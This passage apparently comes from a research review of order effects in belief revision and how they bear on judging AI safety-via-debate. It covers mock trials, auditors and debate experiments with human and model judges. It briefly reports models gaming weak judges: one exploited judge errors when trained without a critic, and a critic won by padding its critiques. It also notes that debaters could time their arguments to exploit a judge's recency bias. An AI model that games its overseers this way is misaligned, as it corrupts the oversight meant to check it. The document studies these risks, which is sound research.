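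Before training, students' final ratings averaged 41.9 when a favourable clue came before an unfavourable one and 50.8 when the order was reversed. This recency effect was still present after the first block of 36 training trials but had disappeared by the third.

In this task, the researchers knew the right answer. In one version, they made friendly and hostile aircraft equally common, and exactly half of the training aircraft with one favourable and one unfavourable clue were friendly, so 50 was the correct rating whichever clue came first. Wang and colleagues argue that experience made students more confident in their beliefs, so they no longer overreacted to new clues. The students' ratings did move less during training, although the decline was not statistically significant in the group that saw mostly hostile aircraft.

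*Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in three experiments with a very similar task. Participants again classified an aircraft by its route and identification, stated their beliefs and received feedback, but order effects persisted. The benefit of feedback is therefore uncertain. Even if feedback works, it requires many similar cases with known answers, which a juror hearing one trial does not have.

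### How stating a judgment changes the next one

The model assumes that a judgment reveals what someone believes at that moment, but stating it may also change how they respond to the next item. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) tested this in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask* by showing people pairs of images and varying whether they rated the first image or only looked at it. In three experiments, rating the first image changed how people rated the second.

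Rating the first image produced a contrast effect on the second. People who had rated a pleasant image then rated an unpleasant one more negatively than people who had only looked at the pleasant image. When the unpleasant image came first, rating it made the pleasant one seem better. The order of the images was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from asking people to rate the first one.

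White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, found the same effect among people who had more reason to answer carefully. In four experiments, 868 managers and professionals from 84 organisations answered questions about their own workplaces. Each person responded twice to the same two statements in the same order, once rating both and once rating only the second. Rating the first statement made the second rating more contrasting by 0.86 to 1.66 standard deviations, a large effect.

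This does not show that the same thing happens when people judge evidence. The images and statements were unrelated to each other, whereas the testimony of two witnesses in a trial bears on the same question. A juror who says the defendant is probably guilty also has a reason to stay consistent, unlike someone rating two photographs. Stating a view made people more rigid in Tetlock's political experiment but had no detectable effect in the Bonn theft experiments.

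These results are also hard to explain with the belief-adjustment model. The 2014 paper argued that, under simple assumptions, the model predicts that rating the first of only two items has no effect. The later paper applied the model in a way that allows for an effect, and the model then predicted the survey answers reasonably well. But the researchers had to decide which of its many parameters to drop and how to restrict the rest. They acknowledge that the effect would have been hard to anticipate from the model.

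### A mock murder trial with both response modes

Qiao and Lagnado compared judging after each item with judging only at the end, using the same legal case for both. They based the case loosely on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Participants read a factual summary and then four pieces of evidence for each side. Some read the prosecution's evidence first and others the defence's.

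In the first study, 81 people received the evidence one piece at a time and made a judgment after each. The other 78 received each side's four pieces together. At every judgment, participants gave a verdict and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. They also estimated how likely the evidence would be if she were guilty and if she were innocent.

Among those who judged step by step, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when it came first. Their verdicts also showed a recency effect. In the group that received the evidence in blocks, order had no significant effect on either measure.

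The researchers call the second group the end-of-sequence condition, but its members answered twice, once after each side's evidence, because the Bayesian analysis required a measure of their opinion before the second block. No group judged only once, so the study cannot show what happens when jurors give no opinion until the end.

In one way, this makes the result more of a problem for the belief-adjustment model. People who answer after each of two blocks respond step by step to two large items. In the model, a block of four pieces has the same effect as one item of their combined strength, so these participants should have shown as much recency as those who judged each piece. Qiao and Lagnado had recognised that recency could occur if people treated each block as an item. They suggest that participants instead built a coherent story from all the evidence, as the psychologists Nancy Pennington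 and Reid Hastie argue that jurors do. Such a story depends more on how events fit together than on which side spoke first.

The study provides less conclusive evidence about the difference between the two groups. The test statistics imply an order effect of about 5 percentage points in the block group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval extending about 10 points either way, so an effect of up to 15 points remains possible. If the 5-point difference was also a recency effect, step-by-step judgment increased the order effect by about 14 points, and the interval for that increase just includes zero. The paper reports a significant interaction between order, response mode and stage of the trial, but this also reflects the ratings people gave halfway through, so it does not directly compare the final order effects.

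The second study, with 93 people in the analysis, mixed the response modes. Participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then received the other side's four pieces together. The average final probability of guilt was 61 per cent when the prosecution came last and 55 per cent when it came first. Neither this difference nor the difference in verdicts was statistically significant.

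Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises when people process the later evidence step by step. The finding fits this explanation, but a better test would present the first side's evidence as a block and the second side's piece by piece. If the explanation is right, recency should return. The second study also had no step-by-step group, so its participants are compared with different people in an earlier experiment. The second study's confidence interval again includes a recency effect of about 15 points.

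Besides stating a verdict eight times, the step-by-step group considered after each piece of evidence how likely it would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. These questions may have made each piece more memorable or encouraged people to treat it separately from the others. A juror who only moved a slider after each witness might therefore show less recency.

### When each step looks rational

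Qiao and Lagnado used the likelihood questions to check whether people revised their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. They calculated a likelihood ratio from each participant's answers and combined it with the participant's previous estimate to predict the next one.

In the step-by-step group, people's estimates did not differ significantly from these predictions at any individual stage. This is compatible with the recency effect because the calculation uses the strength each participant gave the evidence at the time, which could depend on the order. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order only if each piece of evidence has the same strength in both.

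A juror might hear two opposing items of evidence that should have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. If she finds whichever comes second slightly more convincing, she might treat its ratio as 5 or 1/5. Starting from even odds, she ends at odds of 4 × 1/5, a credence of 0.44, if the item favoring the hypothesis comes first, and 1/4 × 5, a credence of 0.56, if it comes second. She shows recency even though every step follows Bayes' rule given her own view of the evidence. Small departures from the rule could also build up over eight pieces of evidence. People's estimates differed detectably from the predictions across all the stages together, even though no single stage stood out.

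The group that judged in blocks showed no significant order effect but followed Bayes' rule less closely. When the defence's evidence came last, its members put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, while their own earlier beliefs and ratings implied 0.63. The second study produced a similar pattern:

| Second side heard | Predicted probability of guilt | Actual probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
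| Defence | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Prosecution | 0.49 | 0.61 |

If people had followed their own ratings, they would have shown a primacy effect of 21 percentage points. Instead, they moved further towards the second side than those ratings justified, although the difference between prediction and estimate was not statistically significant when the prosecution came last. The order effect almost disappeared, perhaps because two errors cancelled each other out rather than because people assessed the evidence evenly.

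The ratings may also be misleading, because it is hard to judge how likely four separate facts are, taken together, if someone is guilty. People who are unsure may give similar answers for guilt and innocence, which makes the evidence look weak and keeps the predicted probability close to the previous one. Their actual estimates would then look like overreactions even if they had weighed the evidence correctly. Qiao and Lagnado mention this difficulty as a possible explanation, along with the tendency to leave out or play down evidence that does not fit one's story.

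The case was also short, taking participants about nine minutes, and the researchers suggest that it may have been too simple to make people update their judgments as they went along. A trial that lasts for days would strain memory more, so the lack of an order effect in the block group may not carry over to it.

### Reviewing the evidence before deciding

A judge who has assessed each item can still review the evidence before giving a final answer. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, tested this with staff auditors who judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Unlike the auditors in Kennedy's 1993 study of accountability, these auditors showed recency, but a simple self-review technique eliminated it. Auditors who used the technique were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their judgment of the company.

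Staff auditors' judgments often determine what goes into the audit file and give senior auditors a starting point, so recency at this stage can influence the final opinion. Ashton and Kennedy consider the technique extremely easy to use. It also lets auditors assess items as they arrive and, unlike the training in the aircraft experiments, needs no feedback on earlier cases.

According to the belief-adjustment model, the effect of reviewing evidence depends on how people review it. Suppose the judge in the two-item example reviews the items one at a time in their original order, adjusting her belief as if each were new. Her final beliefs for the two orders move from 0.42 and 0.58 to 0.39 and 0.61, a larger recency effect. If she reviews the items in reverse order, she ends at 0.55 and 0.45, a primacy effect. If she instead returns to her starting belief and weighs both items together, she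 ends at 0.5 in either order because the items are equal and opposite.

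## How AI debates are judged and whether order affects the verdict

Anyone running an AI debate has to decide when the judge states a view, who speaks last, and what the judge gains by being right. Most researchers have made these choices to test whether debate helps judges find the correct answer, so their results on order are mostly by-products, and some are weaker evidence than they appear.

### What judges are asked to do

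Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) originally proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The first experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a picture, and with six pixels debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

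Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human judges, and mostly human debaters as stand-ins for capable future systems. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. The debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and stated a credence in each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
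3. The judge stated a new credence, commented if he or she wished, and either stopped the debate or asked for another round.
4. Debater A replied, then debater B, and the judge saw both replies together before returning to step 3.

Debater B therefore had the last word in every round after the openings. The researchers assigned the answers to the debaters at random, so this should have helped the correct answer about as often as the wrong one.

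The researchers paid judges by the hour, whatever their verdicts, but ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score:

score = log₂(final credence in the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stopped immediately with a credence of 0.5 scored −1. Each extra round lowered a judge's score by as much as ending with a credence of 0.77 in the correct answer instead of 0.80. Judges learned the right answer after each debate, so the ranking was a mild form of outcome accountability. They were right in 84 per cent of debates between people, and in 74 per cent of cases when they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

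*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but had language models debate for three rounds. Both debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither had the last word. In the "static" version, the judge read the finished transcript and gave a single credence between 5 and 95 per cent. In the "interactive" version, the judge could also comment or ask questions after each round. The researchers randomised which answer came first and gave judges no feedback after training. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

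In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with models and extended the tests to nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. The judge model answered after the debate, which normally lasted three rounds.

Later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge first said whether a factual claim about the disease was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated the claim for three rounds, with debater A speaking first, debater B second and the judge third. At the end, the judge gave a new verdict, justified it in writing and rated their confidence again. Across the 448 debates, judges'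 accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before the debate to 70.1 per cent after it.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to solve detective stories. Two models accused different suspects in six alternating speeches: two accounts of the facts, two arguments and two rebuttals. The judges had to open the speeches in order but could reread earlier ones, and they gave a single verdict at the end. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose the real culprit.

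The procedures differ in most of the respects that matter for order effects:

| Experiment | Judges | When the judge states a view | Who decides the length | Order of speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues (proposal) | People | At the end | Experimenter | Alternating |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Before the debate and after every round | Judge | Openings together, then A before B |
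| Khan and colleagues, static | People and models | At the end | Experimenter | Both at once |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | People and models | At the end, with optional comments after each round | Experimenter | Both at once |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | At the end | Experimenter | Both at once, or A before B |
| Rahman and colleagues | People and models | Before and after the debate | Experimenter | A before B |
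| Liu and colleagues | People | At the end | Experimenter | Alternating |

### Speaking order and human judges

Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for whoever speaks first. Judges identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. In debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent.

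This would be a striking primacy effect if order were the only difference between the two groups of debates. But the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each. The accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts shows why this is a problem:

| Story | Who spoke first | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Debater accusing the culprit | 72% |
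| *The Diamond Necklace* | Debater accusing the culprit | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Debater accusing an innocent suspect | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Debater accusing an innocent suspect | 29% |

The truthful debater may have won more often in the top two stories because of speaking first, or because those mysteries were easier. The researchers say that balancing the order across stories rules out this confusion, but two stories per order are too few to do that. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the truthful debater speak first, so even if order had no effect, a random assignment would pick the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported significance test gives a probability below one in a thousand, but it treats the 369 judges as independent even though they shared four stories.

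A second result has the same weakness. When one side used a rhetorical trick, judges chose that side 67 per cent of the time if it spoke first and 50 per cent if it spoke second. We would expect this gap if judges simply found the first speaker's case more convincing in most of these stories, whether because of its position or its content. Running each story in both orders would have helped, although it would have changed the speeches too.

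The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and this main finding does not depend on speaking order. One trick was to keep referring back to the facts in the debater's own opening, to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. Its estimated effect was 9.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so it may not have worked.

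Khan and colleagues found that the order of the answers had little effect on human judges of debates. Because the debaters wrote simultaneously, this result applies to the layout of the transcript, not to the advantage of replying last.

#### Early leanings

A judge's early view can also affect the verdict even when speaking order is the same. In the COVID-19 debates, judges whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 61.5 per cent of the time if they started with low confidence, but 33.3 per cent if they started with high confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly found that judges who began less confident benefited more from debate.

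Neither finding is evidence of a primacy effect. These judges formed their opinions before the debate, and even an unbiased judge following Bayes' rule would need stronger evidence to overturn a more confident belief. To show bias, researchers would need to know how strong the judges' reasons for their initial opinions were, or create those opinions themselves.

Judges also form leanings during debates, and many disclose them. When Khan and colleagues trained a model judge on transcripts from the earlier human debates, they removed the judges' final comments because judges often wrote that they were leaning towards one answer. Debaters in those debates could also see the judge's credence after each round, so, unlike witnesses in a written mock trial, they could aim their next speeches at the judge's current belief.

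A judge who is allowed to end a debate can turn an early leaning into a verdict before hearing the rest. Michael and colleagues examined debates between people in which the judge reached the wrong verdict. In 25 per cent of them (about six debates), the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 per cent (about two), the judge had changed sides and stopped immediately, so the debaters had no chance to challenge the new reasoning. The sample is small, and because it includes only mistakes, it doesn't show whether judges who stopped early were wrong more often than those who continued.

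The scoring rule makes it sensible for a very confident judge to stop the debate. A judge with a credence of 0.995 expects to lose about 0.045 points from the remaining uncertainty. Another round deducts 0.05 points, so continuing would lower the judge's expected score even if that round settled the question. The rule works well if such confidence is justified, but judges who gave credences above 90 per cent were overconfident. When a judge stops early, only the opening speeches can influence the verdict, because the debaters never write the later ones.

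Judges may not notice how early they decide. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 judges, and none said that they usually decided after the first round. But Klein and O'Brien found that people are bad at recognizing when they make up their minds, so these answers are weak evidence of when the judges actually decided.

### Listed first or speaking last

In research on model judges, "position bias" often refers to several different preferences. A model might favour the answer labelled A, the speech printed first, or the debater who replies last. Researchers can change the labels or the printed order without altering the arguments, but changing who replies last usually changes the arguments too.

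Khan and colleagues showed model judges the same debate twice, swapping the two answers and their debaters the second time. Because the debaters had written simultaneously and the speeches stayed the same, any change in the verdict came from the presentation or from randomness in the model's answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the most position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo showed about as much as people did. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when the swap changed its verdict, but it sometimes gave opposite answers with more than 98 per cent confidence each time.

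Kenton and colleagues found that judge models often preferred one answer position, and that the preference was stronger in debate than when the model answered alone or heard from a single adviser. Averaging over both orders didn't remove the preference and only made its measurement less noisy. They concluded that randomising the position was enough when measuring average accuracy. Randomising stops the bias from favouring correct answers overall, but the bias can still decide an individual debate.

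The researchers tested the last speaker's advantage separately. In one version of the debate, both models wrote at the same time. In the other, one model could read its opponent's latest argument before writing its own, so it could rebut the opponent's final argument without facing a rebuttal. The results did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

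That conclusion may be too strong. If the test compared average accuracy, as most of their other tests did, it could miss even a large advantage for Bob. Suppose a judge is right 70 per cent of the time when the debaters write simultaneously. When Bob speaks last, the judge might be right 80 per cent of the time if Bob has the correct answer and 60 per cent if he has the wrong one:

average accuracy = (80 + 60) / 2 = 70 per cent

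Bob would win 60 per cent of debates, up from 50, but average accuracy would not change. Comparing how often Bob wins in the two versions would reveal the advantage.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 significantly favoured the side that spoke last. The researchers always listed the "Pro" side first among the possible answers, so a preference for the first label could not explain the result. GPT-3.5 also preferred some labels to others, but the effect appeared with all of the several label pairs they tried. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since a closing speaker can answer everything the opponent has said. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the result may not apply to them.

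*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on legal arguments. Eight of the judge models significantly favoured one position. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

A judge can be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall. GPT-5.1, with medium reasoning, chose the first party 50.9 per cent of the time, yet reversing the order changed its verdict in 17.2 per cent of trials. It may have favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others, so that the two tendencies cancelled out.

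Some of these reversals would probably have happened without any change in order, because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. When GPT-5.1 received no arguments, it gave its more common answer 93 per cent of the time. Two independent runs with that consistency would disagree in about this share of cases:

2 × 0.93 × 0.07 ≈ 13 per cent

So randomness could account for most of the 17.2 per cent, although reading arguments may make the model more consistent or less. Randomness is a less likely explanation for the model at 58 per cent, because two independent runs with the same chance of each verdict disagree at most half the time.

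### How model beliefs change as evidence accumulates

A judge of a debate with several rounds has to combine early and late arguments, which is a different task from comparing two finished cases. Two studies from 2026 tested how models combine earlier and later evidence in settings other than debate.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one informative summary first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones, which stayed in the same order. Four of the models showed a primacy effect, changing their beliefs more when the informative summary came first. Two were versions of Qwen3, one that wrote out its reasoning and one that did not. The largest effect came from a classifier that produced a probability without writing anything.

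This differs from the recency effect that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed in the Polish criminal cases. The studies used different models and different material, and neutral padding contains nothing for a model to weigh against the first item. These studies therefore don't show whether model judges generally favour early or late evidence.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) recorded language models' estimates of an unknown function after each new observation and compared them with those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that reaches the same final estimate whatever order the observations arrive in. The language models could finish with different estimates when the same observations arrived in a different order. Of these studies, this one is closest to the situation of a judge who updates after each speech, but the models saw only numerical observations, whereas debaters rebut one another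 and try to persuade the judge.

Some experiments called "debates" have no judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from discussions in which models exchange answers and take a majority vote. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied the second kind and found that when a strong model spoke before two weaker ones instead of after them, it had more influence on the majority answer and the group was more accurate. The weaker models could change their answers after hearing the strong one, so the order affected the speakers rather than a judge who hears both sides.

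The first speaker's influence can also fade as a discussion continues. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. Early in the discussion, all the agents' attitudes leaned to the right when the Republican spoke first and to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whoever had spoken first.

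### Remedies that these experiments did not test

None of the experiments with human judges described here varied when accountability was announced (before or after the debate), whether judges were told to form no leaning until the end, or whether they gave a verdict after every round or only at the end.

Khan and colleagues' comparison of static and interactive debates comes nearest to testing when judges should respond. Human judges were equally accurate in both versions, while model judges did worse in the interactive one. But judges in both versions gave only one credence, at the end. The versions differed in whether someone could question the debaters along the way, and those questions could change the later speeches. Even where accuracy was equal, order may have affected verdicts more in one version than in the other.

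*Debatrix* (2024) describes a model judge that works through a debate one speech at a time. It scores and comments on each speech, stores this analysis, and uses it to judge the next. It picks a winner only after the last speech. As in step-by-step judgment, the judge assesses each part, but it does not have to say who is winning along the way. The auditors in Ashton and Kennedy's experiment who reviewed their evidence before a final decision did something similar.

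Several debate experiments gave judges a reason to be careful. Michael and colleagues ranked them, Liu and colleagues paid them for correct answers, and Rahman and colleagues asked them to justify their verdicts. But each experiment applied its incentive to all its debate judges, so none can show whether the incentive changed how they weighed early and late arguments. The ranking and the payments also required the researchers to know the right answer.

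## Applying each remedy to a debate of several rounds

The case for using these three remedies in AI debate is mostly inferred from mock trials and similar experiments. Researchers have tested some changes to the debate itself, such as having both sides write at the same time. Early accountability and withheld judgment also conflict with rules that debate researchers had good reasons to adopt.

### Accountability before the first speech

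Tetlock's murder-case experiment suggests telling the judge before round one that a reviewer will ask for a justification, without revealing what the reviewer thinks. This may not be enough in a debate of several rounds. If the judge reports a credence of 0.8 after round one and knows the reviewer will see it, she may spend the remaining rounds defending that figure.

In the procedure of Michael and colleagues, judges stated a credence before the debate and after every round. Adding a reviewer to this procedure would create this problem. An organiser could avoid it by asking for no credence until the end, or by promising judges that the reviewer will see only the final verdict and the reasons for it, which helps only if the judges believe the promise.

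Stating an early view doesn't always make judges rigid. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose an answer to a question about an unfamiliar technology, rated their confidence, and then read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of the judges must have changed sides. But nobody had told them to expect a review. Also, no group read the debates without stating a view first, so the result does not show whether stating one made people less likely to change their minds.

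Even when no one can check the judge's answer, a reviewer with the transcript can hold the judge accountable for process by checking whether the judge described the speeches correctly and dealt with the losing side's best argument. The reviewer could look for primacy by asking whether the judge relied on an opening claim that a later speech refuted, and for recency by asking whether the judge overlooked early points that nobody answered. No one has tested such a review on debate judges.

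Accountable judges may also pay too much attention to padding, as Tetlock and Boettger's participants did with Robert's tennis, and debaters can learn to pad their speeches. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a mathematics problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was right. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Nobody held this judge accountable, so the experiment does not show that accountability makes padding more effective, but short speeches are a sensible precaution.

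#### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed that governments use something similar to AI debate. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) argued that a chief executive should turn disagreements among officials into a balanced debate. The executive would make sure that every serious option had an advocate, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affected the decision.

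In a 1985 essay on accountability, Tetlock singled out multiple advocacy as particularly worth studying. He noted that in George's account, it is crucial that the top leaders' views stay unknown. If advisers know what a president wants to hear, recommending it is the easiest way to win approval.

AI debate can give both advocates equal resources, because the debaters can be two copies of the same model, but it does not always keep the judge's views secret from them. The debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could see the judge's credence, whereas those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* did not learn what the judges had believed beforehand. The drawback of secrecy is that a debater who doesn't know what the judge doubts may waste a round on a point the judge already accepts.

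George's condition concerns what the advocates know about the judge, while Tetlock's experiments concern what the judge knows about the reviewer. A debate could withhold both kinds of information, which would make it harder for debaters to tailor their speeches to the judge and for the judge to tailor the verdict to the reviewer.

### Withholding judgment when the judge can stop the debate

A judge who may end the debate once she is confident must keep asking herself who is ahead, so she cannot also obey an instruction to form no leaning. Fixing the number of rounds removes this conflict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so a fixed length of three would add little to the typical debate, although it would cut short those that needed more.

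Michael and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which the judge must wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing sides. This gives the debaters a chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning, but it does not stop her from interpreting their answers in favour of the side she already prefers.

#### Measuring credences along the way

Judges' credences from each round are useful data. Michael and colleagues used them to check calibration, which is whether judges who are 80 per cent confident are right 80 per cent of the time. If judges form no view until the end, they have no credences to report for the earlier rounds.

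Researchers could instead have three groups read different amounts of the debate. One group would read only round one, another would read rounds one and two, and the third would read all three. Each judge would give one credence, so nobody would have an earlier figure to defend. This design needs three times as many judges, and it shows how the average credence changes but not how any individual's does.

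Model judges make this much cheaper, because researchers can give each portion of the transcript to a fresh copy. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a good reason to do so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked language models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, offered advice supposedly from another model, and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed.

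The researchers measured the model's initial confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, so the text it processed later contained no record of the measurement. A person who had just stated a number aloud would remember it.

Hiding an earlier answer may not improve the final one. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that supported it. A model judge that no longer favors its first view might overreact to the last objection, replacing a primacy effect with a recency effect.

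#### Training debaters

Debate training can work without a credence after every speech, unless it rewards each speech for how far it moved the judge. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times at the end of each debate. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the version where Alice could rebut Bob's critique, her rebuttal earned the same reward as her original solution.

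On new problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate training and 72.6 per cent when Alice trained without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for much longer with debate. Without a critic, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge did not need to give an opinion partway through for debate to produce these results.

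#### Whether judges would comply

Model judges may have difficulty remaining undecided. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that picked a side even though their instructions allowed an undecided verdict and they had identified substantial evidence both ways. In one condition, the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Their lists usually included evidence against the side they picked, although for two open-weight judges this happened less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The paper studied final verdicts, but a model that picks a side after listing good evidence for both may do the same after the first round of a debate.

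Warning judges about bias may also make them discount a speech without judging it any better. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, judges who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical trick chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other judges. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to name the real culprit, at 52 and 51 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not warn anyone, and people who spot tricks may differ in other ways. Still, the result resembles that of Luchins, whose readers swung towards the second description after he interrupted them with a warning.

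### Reporting over three rounds

The belief-adjustment model shows how a judge's credence could change over a debate. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and is fully sensitive to evidence. Debaters A and B give three speeches each, all equally strong, so each of A's speeches has a rating of +0.4 and each of B's has a rating of −0.4. If the judge reports after every speech, the credence in A's answer changes as follows:

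| After | A opens each round | B opens each round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first speech | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Round 1, second speech | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Round 2, first speech | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Round 2, second speech | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Round 3, first speech | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Round 3, second speech | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The arguments are evenly matched, but the side that opens always ends at 0.38. The difference between the two orders is 0.16 after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.24 after three, and it would never exceed 0.25 however many rounds were added.

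It levels off because earlier speeches gradually lose their influence on the judge's credence. With these speeches, each round shrinks any earlier difference in credence to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent of its size. If A opened with a speech twice as strong, rated +0.8, A would end at 0.40 instead of 0.38. Saving that speech for round three would bring A to 0.53. Debaters facing such a judge would therefore do best to hold back their strongest argument until the opponent had little chance to answer it.

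If the judge instead evaluates each completed round as a single item, the ratings of +0.4 and −0.4 average to 0, and the judge's credence stays at 0.50 throughout, whichever side opens.

Asking for a credence only after each round controls when the judge reports, but not when her opinion changes. She might read A's speech, privately move to 0.70, read B's speech, and report 0.42. She would still end the debate at 0.38. If the material was complex, the model predicts the same result even if she reported only at the end of the debate. No one has tested whether judges privately update between speeches in this way.

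The nearest evidence comes from Qiao and Lagnado, who found no significant order effect when people judged each side's four pieces of evidence together. But each set of four favoured only one side, whereas a round of debate contains a speech from each. Michael and colleagues showed judges both replies at once, which makes it possible to treat a round as a unit. An organiser could encourage this by asking judges to compare the two speeches point by point before giving a credence.

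The direction of the order effect is also uncertain. If the judge tires and each speech has only 70 per cent of the effect of the one before, the opening side ends at 0.53, a slight primacy effect. Organisers should therefore find out which way their own judges err before choosing a remedy.

### Changing the debate instead of the judge

#### Simultaneous speeches

If both debaters write each round without seeing the other's latest speech, neither can reply last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used this format because earlier work had suggested that judges favour the second speaker when the debaters take turns. The judge still has to read one speech first, so the reading order could still cause a primacy or recency effect.

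Simultaneous writing also leaves both final speeches unanswered. If one debater invents a fact in the last round, the other cannot object. Some researchers restrict closing speeches. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the judging rules discounted late replies to early arguments, and Liu and colleagues barred debaters from introducing new evidence in their rebuttals. Neither experiment compared debates with and without its rule.

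Some debates need a fixed order, because Bob cannot criticise Alice's solution before she has written it. Kenton and colleagues could still add a rebuttal from Alice after Bob's critique. When they used an even weaker judge, Alice learned to exploit it faster, and adding the rebuttal offset this. The rebuttal gave the judge more argument and also gave Alice the last word, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

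#### Swapping the order

With simultaneous speeches, an organiser can show half of the judges A's speech first in each round and the other half B's speech first. This makes it possible to measure the order effect:

gap = average credence in A when A comes first − average credence in A when A comes second

A positive gap means primacy and a negative one means recency. In the three-round example, the gap is 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24.

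Calculating the order effect doesn't require knowing the right answer. Both groups of judges read the same speeches, which justify the same credence in either order. If judges are randomly assigned to an order, a reliable gap between the groups must come from the order, whether the justified credence is 0.2 or 0.9. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* similarly measured order effects on abortion, climate change and gun violence by comparing the debating agents' attitudes under different speaking orders, without deciding who was right.

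*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that rearranging the speeches in a debate where the sides take turns would make it incoherent, since a rebuttal might appear before the claim it rebuts. Researchers would have to run a new debate with the other side opening, which changes the arguments as well as the order.

Measuring the gap accurately takes many human judges. If each gives a simple verdict and the verdicts split about evenly, a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 percentage points either way requires about 190 judges for each order:

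1.96 × √(0.25/190 + 0.25/190) ≈ 0.10

Researchers can spread these judges over many debates, but then they learn only the average gap. They can run fresh copies of a model judge on the same debate in both orders as often as they like. They need several runs per order, because a model's verdict may vary at random.

#### Averaging the two orders

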